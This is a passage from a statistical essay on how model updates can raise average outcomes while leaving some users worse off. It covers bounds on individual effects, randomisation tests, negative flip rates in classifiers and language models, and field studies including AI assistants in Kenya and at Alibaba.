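The maximum occurs when b is the α quantile of the individual effects. The formula is useful when the boundary of the worst-off share falls within a group of users with the same effect. In the earlier example, nine users gain 1 point and one loses 5, so the worst 15% consist of the loser and half of one winner. With b = 1, the formula gives 1 − 0.6/0.15 = −3, the weighted average of −5 and +1.

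For yes/no outcomes, the share of users made worse off and the average effect together determine the average effect on the worst-affected tenth of users. If 4% of users are made worse off and at least another 6% are unaffected, the average for that tenth is −0.4. If 10% or more are made worse off, it is −1.

An A/B test doesn't identify the worst-tenth average either. In Kallus's example, outcomes under both models follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between a user's two outcomes. The worst-tenth average is then the average effect minus 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ). The table applies this formula to an update that raises the mean by 1 point, where outcomes have a standard deviation of 20.

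| Correlation ρ | Share made worse off | Worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | +1 |
| 0.99 | 36.2% | −3.9 |
| 0.9 | 45.5% | −14.7 |
| 0.5 | 48.0% | −34.0 |
| 0 | 48.6% | −48.5 |
| −1 | 49.0% | −69.0 |

The two groups' outcomes are the same in every row, so the test would give the same results in each. The share made worse off hardly changes once the correlation is below 0.9, but the losses of the worst-affected users become several times larger. The share stays below half here only because the example assumes that the individual effects also follow a bell curve.

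Developers often look for harm by comparing the average effects in different subgroups. Kallus proves that this can understate but never overstate how badly the worst-affected users fare. Suppose the ten users above fall into two recorded subgroups of five. The average effect is −0.2 in the subgroup that includes the loser and +1 in the other. An analyst who treated every user's effect as equal to their subgroup's average would calculate a worst-tenth average of −0.2, when it is really −5.

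Any error from using subgroups understates the harm, because the worst-tenth average is the lowest average effect in any group containing a tenth of the users. The analyst can search only groups defined by recorded characteristics, and the worst-affected tenth may not be one of them. A negative result from subgroups is therefore evidence of real harm, but the update may still harm some users even if the result is positive.

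To work out how far the true worst-tenth average could be below the one calculated from subgroups, the developer needs a limit on how much effects vary within subgroups. If no user's effect is more than 5 points below their subgroup's average, the true worst-tenth average is at most 5 points below the calculated one. Kallus also derives a limit from the standard deviation of effects within subgroups. When all subgroups have the same average effect and standard deviation, the worst-tenth average can be as low as three standard deviations below the average effect. But an A/B test doesn't measure that standard deviation, so the developer must either assume a correlation between users' outcomes with and without the update or accept the widest range of possible values.

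### Job counselling in France

Kallus applied these methods to a large experiment that Behaghel and colleagues had analysed. The experiment randomly assigned unemployed people in France to standard services, intensive counselling by a public agency, or similar counselling by private agencies. Kallus imagined that the private programme was already in place and that a policymaker was considering replacing it with the public one. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months.

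The switch to the public programme raised the re-employment rate by 1.22 percentage points, or 4.9%, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8 points. A policymaker might reasonably accept this change, especially if it saved money. Kallus then estimated how the effect varied with characteristics such as age, education, work experience, region and previous unemployment. He found, at 90% confidence, that the switch had a negative average effect on a group containing about 56% of the job seekers. He detected no significant risk when he used only age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region.

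The 56% figure is larger than the share of people made worse off. If 1.22 points is a 4.9% increase, about 25% of people found work with private counselling, and only they could lose from the switch. More than half of the 56% must therefore have gained or been unaffected. The case is also an imperfect example of a positive average that hides harm, because the confidence interval for the average effect includes zero.

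In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus used the same experiment to bound the share of people made worse off. When he didn't use people's recorded characteristics, the lower limit was zero for switching from private to public counselling and for switching from standard services to either kind. When he used them, all three lower limits were above zero, even after he allowed for sampling error. The characteristics predicted outcomes rather poorly, but they were enough to show that each switch would have kept some people from getting a job within the six months.

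### Testing how many users gained

Real experiments have a limited number of users, so chance also affects which people end up in which group. A randomisation test calculates how often random assignment alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Caughey and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to quantiles of individual effects. Su and Li extended it to experiments that randomise separately within subgroups, and Chen and Li (2026) obtained tighter results by analysing the two groups of users separately before combining them. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure and develop it further in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*.

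Suppose ten users take part in a test. The five with the old model score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the five with the new model score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The developer wants to test the hypothesis that at most one of the new-model users gained from the update.

1. Assume that the exception is the user who scored 10, and let that user's gain be unlimited. Without the update, this user would then have come last.
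2. Assume that the other four new-model users gained nothing, so they would have scored 6, 7, 8 and 9 anyway.
3. Rank all ten users by these assumed scores, from lowest to highest. The new-model users have ranks 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to 35.
4. Count how many of the 252 possible ways to choose five users out of ten give a total of 35 or more. There are 19, or 7.5%.

The developer can reject the hypothesis at the 10% significance level. Treating the top scorer as the exception, with an unlimited gain, lowers the new-model users' ranks as much as the hypothesis allows. Every other version of the hypothesis fits the data at least as badly, so the test needs no assumption about the shape of the effects or how users' two outcomes are related.

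The developer next tests whether at most two users gained. The two top scorers move to the bottom of the ranking, which reduces the rank total to 30. Of the 252 possible choices, 87 (34.5%) give a total at least that high. The test does not reject this hypothesis, so the developer can say with 90% confidence only that at least two of the five gained.

To test for gains of more than c points, the developer subtracts c from the scores of all new-model users except the assumed exceptions. The developer repeats the test for every c and every number of exceptions, and keeps the values that the test does not reject. This procedure, called inverting the test, gives a lower limit for each quantile of the individual effects. The limits hold for all quantiles at once, so the developer can examine them all without increasing the risk of error.

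Reversing the signs of the outcomes gives a minimum number of users who lost, although detecting rare harm takes many more users. Swapping the labels of the two groups gives limits on what the old-model users would have gained. The developer can then combine these with the limits for the new-model users to cover everyone. If each set has 95% confidence, the combined set has at least 90% confidence.

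Adding up ranks is only one way to compare the groups, and the choice of method can change the result a lot. Kim and colleagues analysed a trial of a course on electric circuits for fourth-grade teachers, which measured the change in each teacher's knowledge of the subject. There were 164 teachers in the course and 69 in the control group. Using the usual sum of ranks (the Wilcoxon statistic), they could conclude with 90% confidence that at least 34% of teachers benefited. With versions that give extra weight to high ranks, the figure was 52%, 50% or 21%, depending on the weight.

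All four statements are valid, but a researcher who tried every version and reported only the best would overstate the confidence in that result. Kim and colleagues instead standardise the statistics, take the largest, and compare it with the largest values that random assignment would produce. This combined test showed that at least 50% of the teachers benefited, without the researchers having to guess the best weighting in advance.

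### How close a test can get to the bounds

Du and Li prove that the method need not waste information, even though it makes the cautious assumption that some users' gains are unlimited. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which finds the outcome level at which the shares of users at or below it differ most between the two groups. In the ten-user test of whether at most one user gained, all five old-model users and only one of the five new-model users have assumed scores of 5 or less, a gap of 80 percentage points. Only 10 of the 252 possible assignments (4%) produce a gap that large. The sum of ranks gave 7.5% for the same hypothesis.

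Du and Li compare their results with the lowest value that a quantile of the individual effects could have if the analyst knew both outcome distributions exactly. For quantile β, that value is

maximum over u from 0 to β of { Q₁(u) − Q₀(u + 1 − β) }

where Q₀ and Q₁ are the quantiles of outcomes under the old and new models. It occurs when the lowest new outcomes belong to the users with the highest old outcomes. In the five-user example, the three lowest new outcomes (1.5, 2.5 and 3.5) would go to the users who had 3, 4 and 5. Each would lose 1.5 points, so the median effect could be as low as −1.5, as in the third row of the first table.

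Under mild conditions, the limits from Du and Li's test approach or exceed this value as the number of users grows. No method that uses only the two outcome distributions can guarantee a higher limit. In their simulations, limits from the Wilcoxon statistic were still visibly too low with 100,000 users.

They also prove that their limit for quantile β equals the same formula applied to the observed outcomes at a slightly lower quantile. For 90% confidence about all users, that quantile is lower by about 5.5 percentage points with 1,000 users in each group and about half a point with 100,000. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem in a large A/B test. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing how users' two outcomes are related, and a larger sample can't reduce that uncertainty.

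Du and Li's data example shows how much uncertainty can remain. They used an experiment in which Keller and colleagues randomly assigned 2,200 people to training in vocabulary or mathematics, and studied the effect on vocabulary scores. The table gives lower limits for several quantiles of the individual effects, with 90% confidence that all the limits hold together.

| Method | 30th percentile | Median | 70th percentile | 80th percentile | 90th percentile |
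|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon | no limit | no limit | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | −7 | −3 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, after subtracting the pre-test score | −4 | −2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The results show that at least a fifth of the participants scored 1 or more points higher than they would have after mathematics training. But they don't show that most participants gained, since the median effect could be as low as −2. Vocabulary training is one of the most likely ways to improve vocabulary scores, so a developer testing a modest model update probably won't get a clearer answer from the same kind of data.

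Subtracting the pre-test score raised the limit for the median from −3 to −2. The subtraction removes some of the differences between people without changing anyone's individual effect, because the same number comes off both of a person's potential outcomes. Du and Li also derive the best adjustment for a chosen quantile. When they estimated it on half of the participants and applied it to the other half, the limit for the median was −1, no higher than the limit from subtracting the pre-test score in that same half. In one of their two simulated settings, however, the best adjustment for the median made the limits worse at most other quantiles.

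### Evidence that the median effect is positive

A developer can show from an A/B test alone that most users gained only if the two groups' outcomes are very far apart. For some score, the percentage of users at or below it must be more than 50 points higher with the old model than with the new one. For example, if 70% of users would score 50 or less with the old model and only 15% would with the new one, at least 55% of users must have moved from 50 or less to above 50, so most gained. To allow for sampling error at 90% confidence, Du and Li's method requires a gap of about 55.5 points with 1,000 users in each group, or 50.5 with 100,000.

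If outcomes in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of this size means that the mean has risen by more than 1.35 standard deviations, or more than 27 points if the standard deviation is 20. Hand's paradox also becomes impossible when the rise is that large.

Good predictors lower this requirement, because only the variation they leave unexplained counts. Suppose earlier scores explain 75% of the variance, the remaining variation follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the average effect doesn't depend on earlier scores. The relevant standard deviation then falls from 20 to 10, so a rise of 13.5 points in the mean would be enough to prove that most users gained. If the mean rose by only 1 point, earlier scores would have to explain more than 99.8% of the variance. Each user's earlier scores are worth collecting, but they're unlikely to predict later scores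 that well.

For a yes/no outcome, the median effect is positive only if more than half of users go from failure to success. An A/B test can prove this if, for example, the success rate rises from 20% to 75%. The weaker claim that the update left most users no worse off is much easier to support. For retention, the rise from 60% to 63% is enough to show it.

For small changes in a score, the developer has to add an assumption or data about how each user's outcomes under the two models are related. It can assume that users rank in the same order under both models, or that the two outcomes are highly correlated, and defend that assumption for the particular product. Or it can collect data from the same users with both models.

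## Comparing the old and new model on the same user

A developer can often test both the old and the new model on the same user. In a replay, the developer runs both models on requests the user has already sent, then counts how many answers improved and how many got worse. In a switching design, the software randomly picks one of the models for each of the user's conversations, or for each week, and the developer compares the results. Both designs show how one person fares with each model, which an ordinary A/B test can't do.

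### Negative flips

Suppose a user sent 40 requests last month, and the old model answers 30 of them correctly while the new one answers 32. There may be six positive flips, which are requests the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, and four negative flips, which are the reverse. If every request matters equally, the user is better off by two correct answers.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate, which is the number of negative flips divided by all cases. They measured it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a small image classifier, ResNet-18, with a larger one, ResNet-50, cut the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%. These error rates and the flip rate of 4.89% together give the full breakdown:

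| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 64.87% | 4.89% |
| Old model wrong | 9.28% | 20.96% |

An A/B test would show only the two error rates, and based on those, the share of negative flips could have been anything from 0 to 25.85%.

Negative flips occur even when the new model is no more accurate than the old one. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of a network that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on about 5% of the images without changing overall accuracy.

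Language models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied six updates of open-weight models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old models had solved 43 to 125 problems, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of those. On another set, MBPP, each new model failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old model had solved. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the old model got right, which gives higher rates than dividing by all cases. On their definition, the ResNet figure would be 7.0%. They tested small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without extended reasoning, so the rates may differ for the largest current systems.

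The number of flips also depends on how people prompt the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. The update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini had a regression rate of 28.0% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, and going back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. Replacing only the search component that finds documents for a language model can also cause flips, which *RAGFlip* (2026) counts query by query.

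A new mistake can harm a user more than an old one, because people learn where they can rely on a model. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) argues that negative flips interfere with users' mental models of an AI system's abilities, citing Bansal and colleagues (2019) on how users form such models. It also proposes counting changes from one wrong answer to another, since a user may have found ways to cope with the first mistake. Users may find the new mistakes hard to anticipate. In Sheng and Lu's multiple-choice tests, flips mostly occurred on questions where the old model had been unsure, but on HumanEval the old model's confidence predicted flips little better than chance.

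### Reducing flips, and what it costs

Yan and colleagues tried to prevent negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with six times as much weight on the images the old model got right. In the ResNet example, this lowered the negative flip rate from 4.89% to 2.92% but raised the new model's error rate from 25.85% to 26.53%. Per 100 images, the new model made about 2.0 fewer new mistakes but corrected about 2.7 fewer of the old model's mistakes. A developer who cares only about average accuracy would reject this method, but one who gives extra weight to new mistakes might accept it.

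Averaging the predictions of 16 separately trained networks, for both the old and the new version, reduced flips to 1.64% and improved accuracy. But the new version then had 409 million parameters instead of 25 million, so it takes much more computation to run. *ELODI* (2022) describes a way to train a single model to get the low flip rate of such an ensemble. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with updates that add new categories, where flips are most likely. Its method preserves the margins by which the model favors the existing categories.

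Echterhoff and colleagues adapted the idea to language models fine-tuned for a particular task. They train a small add-on to the new model, called a compatibility adapter. When the adapted model predicts the correct next token (a word or part of a word), training pulls it towards the new model, and when it is wrong, training pulls it towards the old one. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. For summaries and other free text, where answers are not simply right or wrong, they score both models' outputs against a reference text and report what share of cases got worse and by how much on average.

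A developer could also keep the old model running and send it the riskiest requests. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending it 10% of requests. In one update of Google's Gemma model, the fallback caught 29.4% of the negative flips on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other cases they highlight, the fallback gave no clear net gain because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

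### From flips to users

A flip rate, like a head-to-head win rate, counts requests, not users. If people used the two ResNet models to sort their photos, and each person's photos were a random draw from ImageNet, about 19% of people with 10 photos would have more negative flips than positive ones. That share would fall to about 10% of people with 100 photos and almost nobody with 1,000, because positive flips are nearly twice as common and chance matters less as the number of photos grows.

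Each user sends a particular mix of requests, so if the new model is worse at recognising birds, a birdwatcher's losses add up with every photo. The developer therefore has to keep each user's requests together and calculate a net result for each user. Pooling all requests first would hide the birdwatchers' losses. Public benchmarks can't be used for this comparison because they have no users to group by.

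### Winners and losers from a new mortgage model

*Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2018) compared two models person by person, using about 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013, to study what happens when lenders adopt machine learning. The study counted a borrower as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on payments within three years, which happened with 0.74% of the loans.

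The older model was a logit, a formula that adds up the contributions of characteristics such as income, credit score and loan size relative to home value. The newer model was a random forest, which combines 500 decision trees and can find interactions between characteristics. Neither model used race. The researchers trained both on 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The forest predicted better, explaining 3.23% of the variation compared with 2.80% for the logit.

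Better predictions leave some borrowers worse off even when the average predicted risk stays the same. Suppose the logit predicts a 1% risk of default for each of 100 borrowers. The forest might separate them into 80 with a risk of 0.5% and 20 with a risk of 3%. The average is still 1%, but 80 borrowers now look safer and 20 look riskier. Fuster and colleagues prove more generally that if a lender can choose from a wider range of formulas, the best predictions keep the same mean and become more spread out.

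To see who won, they calculated each borrower's predicted risk with both models and took the logarithm of the forest's prediction minus the logarithm of the logit's. They then plotted the cumulative distribution of this difference for each racial group. The height of a group's curve at zero is its share of winners, meaning borrowers whose predicted risk is lower under the forest. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers put this share at about 65% among White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers and about 50% among Black and Hispanic borrowers. Since the average prediction should hardly change and most borrowers win, the losers' predicted risk must rise by more, on average, than the winners' falls.

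The racial gap may arise because the forest uses a borrower's other characteristics as a proxy for race. To test this, the researchers added race to the logit, which produced less than 8% of the improvement from switching to the forest. They therefore attribute most of the effect to the forest's greater flexibility. Credit scores vary more among Black and Hispanic borrowers than among White non-Hispanic borrowers, and a flexible model can treat unusual combinations of characteristics very differently from average ones.

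A lower predicted risk does not necessarily mean a better mortgage. The data contain only one interest rate per loan, so the researchers simulated a market of competing lenders to estimate what borrowers would be offered. In the 2020 version by Fuster and colleagues, the forest raised the share of Black borrowers who would get a loan from 77.7% to 79.3%, and the share of White non-Hispanic borrowers from 90.3% to 91.1%. But it also raised the average interest rate for Black borrowers by about 0.04 percentage points and lowered it slightly for White non-Hispanic borrowers. Rates became more unequal within every group, and most of all among Black borrowers. Someone could therefore have a higher predicted risk under the new model and still be better off, for example if they get an expensive loan but would otherwise have got none.

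### What a replay leaves out

Lenders can rescore an old application because the applicant's income doesn't depend on which model scores the application. Conversations are harder to replay. A user's second message is a reply to the old model's first answer, and it may make no sense after the new model's answer. The developer can replay just the opening request, which ignores most of a long conversation, or use another model to simulate the user, which adds a source of error. Tasks where an AI agent sends emails or edits files are even harder to replay, since the developer has to rebuild the state of the user's computer at the time.

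The recorded requests also reflect what people had learned to ask the old model. If that model was bad at statistics, users with statistical questions may have stopped asking them or left, so a replay would miss the benefit of an update that fixes the problem. It would also miss any loss to users who come to trust the new model too much. The judgment of each replayed answer is also only a proxy outcome.

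### Switching models from week to week

Switching a user between the two models can measure real outcomes, because the user works with both. Doctors use the same approach, called an N-of-1 trial, for some stable chronic conditions. If a coin toss decides which model the user gets each week, the difference between the user's average results with the two models is an unbiased estimate of the update's effect on that user, provided that each week's result isn't affected by which model the user had in other weeks.

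This condition fails when effects carry over. Suppose a new tutoring model raises a student's homework score by 3 points in any week she uses it, but each week of use also lowers all her later scores by half a point, because she practises less. If a coin toss picks the model each week, the accumulated loss lowers her scores by the same amount on average under both models, so the comparison shows a gain of 3 points. But if she used the new model every week, by week 20 she would score 6.5 points lower than if she had always used the old one.

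Switching users between models can also hide an update's benefits. An update may need a month of practice before it saves any time, and a user who keeps switching never gets that practice. Some people may also be annoyed that their assistant changes every week. Developers can discard the first few days of data after each switch, which helps if the effects of the previous model fade quickly but can't remove a lasting change in skill or habits. To measure learning or dependence, they have to keep each user on one model for a long time, as in an ordinary A/B test.

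Switching models between conversations provides much more data than switching each week, but only for people who have many conversations. It also makes carry-over more likely, since a user may return to the same problem an hour later with the other model, so it suits short, separate tasks such as translating a letter.

### How noise makes users look worse off

Suppose an update raises every user's weekly score by exactly 1 point, and each user's score also varies from week to week for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10. The developer records two weeks with each model. If s is the weekly standard deviation and m is the number of weeks with each model, the noise in a user's measured change has a standard deviation of

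s × √(2/m)

With s = 10 and m = 2, this is 10 points. A histogram of the measured changes would show 46% of users below zero, although nobody is worse off. The share would still be 46% with a million users. More data per user would reduce it, but slowly. After 200 weeks with each model, the noise would fall to 1 point, and 16% of users would still appear worse off.

Replays are also noisy, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If both models have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, running each once will produce a negative flip 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), even though they are equally accurate on that question. Sheng and Lu avoided this by making the models always pick the most likely next token, but products often don't do this.

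*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) instead runs each model several times on every test question and applies the Reliable Change Index, a method from clinical psychology. The index divides the measured change by its standard error, and a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) applies the index to people. It estimates the noise from how much each control-group member's empathy score varied between conversations, then classifies each participant as reliably improved, reliably declined or not reliably changed.

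The index is useful for finding users who were probably harmed, but not for counting them. Suppose the measured changes follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 12, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Only 2% of users would show the 19.6-point drop needed to count as a reliable decline. Noise alone would produce about that many if the update had no effect on anyone, yet many more than 2% may have lost a few points.

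### Correcting the share made worse off

In the same example, 34% of users have a measured change below zero. If the noise is unrelated to the true effects, the two variances add up, so the developer can subtract one from the other:

standard deviation of the true effects = √(12² − 10²) = 6.6

The true effects have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 6.6. If they also follow a bell curve, 23% of them are below zero, which is the corrected share of users made worse off. The developer can estimate the noise by comparing weeks in which a user's model didn't change.

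Correcting each user's result first and then counting the negative ones would miss more than half of the users who lost. With these numbers, the best estimate for a user moves about 70% of the way from the measured change towards the mean, so someone with a measured loss of 7 points probably gained about 1. These estimates are the most accurate guesses for individuals, but they vary less than the true effects, and only 9% of them fall below zero.

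The 23% also depends on assuming a bell curve. All the distributions in this table have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 6.6, so the measured changes would have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 12 in every case.

| True effects | Share made worse off | Worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 23% | −6.6 |
| 90% gain 2.8 points, 10% gain 24.9 | 0% | +2.8 |
| 90% gain 7.2 points, 10% lose 14.9 | 10% | −14.9 |
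| 40% gain 13.1 points, 60% lose 0.4 | 60% | −0.4 |

A developer who assumes a bell curve rules out the skew they are trying to detect, and would report 23% for all four.

Deconvolution estimates the distribution of true effects without assuming its shape in advance. Because it uses the whole histogram of measured changes, it requires the full distribution of the noise, not just its standard deviation. If the noise is skewed or has heavy tails and the developer assumes a bell curve, they will mistake extreme noise for effects of the update. The developer also has to account for noisier results from light users and for the possibility that the new model makes outcomes more variable.

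Even if the noise is known exactly, fine detail in the true distribution is very hard to recover. Any distribution can be described as a sum of waves of different lengths, and noise flattens the short ones most. Bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 10 points reduces a wave 20 points long to 0.7% of its height. To restore that wave, deconvolution has to magnify it about 140 times, along with the random errors in the histogram. Estimating the wave well requires either a very large number of users or an assumption that the true distribution is smooth.

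At this noise level, no realistic amount of data could separate users who lost 0.4 points from users who gained 0.4. Estimating how many lost more than, say, 10 points is easier. Collecting more data from each user helps more than adding users. With eight weeks on each model instead of two, the noise falls from 10 points to 5, and the 20-point wave keeps 29% of its height.

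## Measured cases in which the average and the majority diverge

Most field studies of AI assistants can't count who gained and who lost, so they usually report average effects for several subgroups. A few studies estimate the share of people who gained from a model of people's behaviour. Proving that most people lost is harder, because the lower limit on the share made worse off has to exceed 50%. As of December 2026, no public study appears to prove this for a language-model update that raised the average outcome.

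### Opposite effects in different subgroups

In Kenya, an AI business assistant seems to have helped stronger businesses and harmed weaker ones. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements and surveyed them three times before the trial. They randomly assigned about half to receive a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp with three to five practical suggestions. The others got business training guides, so that both groups had received help and neither had more reason to give flattering answers. The researchers asked about revenue and profit four times over two months and combined the answers into one index.

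The latest version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, reports no detectable average effect. Entrepreneurs who were below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those above it "may have benefited by over 15%". The table takes its estimates from the 2024 draft and its p-values from the appendix to the published version. Otis and colleagues corrected those p-values for testing several effects at once.

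| Entrepreneurs | Effect in standard deviations (2024 draft) | 95% confidence interval (2024 draft) | Corrected p-value (published version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Below the median before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Above the median before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Difference between the two halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.02 |

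The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, whose confidence interval includes zero. The estimated loss varies slightly between versions of the paper. Otis and colleagues put it at about 8% in the abstract of their 2023 working paper, for example.

In the 2024 draft, the researchers thought that weaker entrepreneurs did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In the published version, they find no sign that the questions or the assistant's advice caused the split, and attribute it to which suggestions people chose to follow. According to a Columbia Business School article based on comments from co-author David Holtz, weaker entrepreneurs more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. These can reduce revenue or raise costs without solving the underlying problem. Stronger entrepreneurs tended to pick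 suggestions that fitted their circumstances. The researchers assigned access to the assistant at random, but people chose which advice to follow, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the split.

The trial does not show that most entrepreneurs lost. The weaker group is half of the sample by definition, and its average loss doesn't mean that everyone in it lost. Some of the stronger entrepreneurs may also have done worse.

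The effects probably varied a lot within each half too. After the assistant became available, monthly profits had a standard deviation of 34,083 Kenyan shillings in the group that had it and 27,924 in the group that didn't. Taken at face value, these figures imply that individual effects on monthly profit had a standard deviation of at least 6,159 shillings, while the two groups' means differed by only 288. At those values, Cantelli's inequality is consistent with as many as 99.8% of entrepreneurs seeing no gain. But profits have a heavy tail, so a few very successful businesses could explain much of the difference between the standard deviations.

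At Alibaba, by contrast, the weakest workers gained the most. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the company randomly gave some of its customer-service agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. The agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. On average, customers gave higher ratings to the agents who had the assistant. The table divides the agents into fifths by their ratings before the experiment.

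| Agents' earlier ratings | Change in rating (scale of 1 to 5) | Change in share of dissatisfied customers | Change in time needed to identify the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 points | −6.4% |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | −5.1 points | −10.4% |
| Third fifth | +0.08 | −2.1 points | −10.9% |
| Fourth fifth | no clear effect | no clear effect | −7.1% |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 points | −3.9% |

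If each fifth counts equally and the effect on the fourth is zero, the average gain is about 0.16 points. Nearly all of it comes from the lowest-rated fifth, because the gains and losses in the other four nearly cancel out. The average alone could therefore mislead a manager about how much a typical agent's ratings would improve.

Top-rated workers often slip back towards the average anyway, but Ni and colleagues compared top-rated agents who had the assistant with equally rated agents who didn't. They suspect that the assistant disrupted the top-rated agents' way of working. When these agents used it, they replied more slowly and seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats before coming back. Agents in every quintile became faster at identifying problems, so a company that measured only this speed would have found no group worse off.

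Dividing people by how much they use a tool is riskier than dividing them by their earlier results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set a target of doubling output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The monthly mean per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Its main estimate is that AI raised adopters' output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

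The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. But He and colleagues defined these groups by how much people used AI after adopting it. Developers with more work may have used AI more for that reason, so the difference between the groups may not be an effect of AI. The company also didn't assign AI use at random, and estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42% under other statistical methods.

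This study comes closest to measuring model updates. Anthropic released three models during the period, and He and colleagues tested whether AI users' output rose more after each release than that of coworkers who weren't using AI. The estimated extra change was +17% after Sonnet 4.5, −1% after Opus 4.5 and −22% after Opus 4.6, but none of these figures was statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers ran the test with a made-up release date in August 2025, they got +9%. Only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the company's logs didn't record which model anyone used. The data therefore can't show whether any of the updates helped developers on average or how many developers they left worse off.

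He et al. also don't report how many developers' output fell. Even that number wouldn't account for the extra reviewing, because each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. A developer could write more code and still be worse off if reviewing other people's code took up the time saved.

### A majority of winners and a lower average

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) found the reverse of the ten-user example, with most customers gaining while the average fell. Dubé and Misra worked with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, which charged small employers $99 a month. In 2015 they showed each of 7,867 potential customers one of ten prices, chosen at random. At $19, 36% subscribed, and at $399, 11% did.

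Dubé and Misra used these data to estimate a demand model, which predicts how likely each customer is to subscribe at any price:

chance of subscribing = 1 / (1 + exp(−a − b × price))

The numbers a and b depend on what the customer entered when registering, such as the company's location and the kind of job it wanted to fill. The researchers used a machine-learning method to select the useful characteristics from 133 variables. With this model, they calculated the most profitable single price, $327, and the most profitable price for each customer.

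The personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, and 63% of them were below the single price of $327. Yet average consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, fell by 25%, from about $95 to $71 per potential customer. The customers willing to pay the most lost far more than the others gained. The size of the fall depends heavily on the highest prices. With prices capped at $499, the most ZipRecruiter was willing to charge, average surplus was only 2% lower than with the single price.

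Each customer saw only one price, so the researchers had to infer what the same customer would have done at another. They assumed that the recorded characteristics capture people's preferences, and that customers with the same characteristics otherwise differ only by chance. If these assumptions are wrong, the estimates of how much particular customers gained or lost may be wrong too. The direction of the change is more certain, because a lower price can't make a customer worse off. The estimated sizes of the largest losses are less reliable, because about a quarter of the personal prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment.

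In a second experiment, Dubé and Misra tested the model on new customers. Personal prices of up to $499 brought in $41.59 per potential customer, close to the predicted $41.05. A single price of $249 brought in $37.79, compared with a predicted $38.37. These results support the model's predictions for large groups, but they don't test the gains it predicts for individuals. The mortgage study described earlier also relied on a simulated market to estimate who would get a better loan.

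Most of the 63% also received only a better offer and would not subscribe at either price. The model predicts that about 12% of potential customers would subscribe at $327 and about 12% at their personal prices. At most about 24% would therefore subscribe at one price or the other, and the remaining 76% or so would pay nothing either way.

The share of winners also depends on the price used for comparison. Every personal price was above the $99 ZipRecruiter was charging at the time, so nobody would have paid less. After the first experiment, the company raised its standard price to $249. The median personal price was $277, so at least half of the customers would have had a personal price above the new standard price.

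### What a small average leaves open

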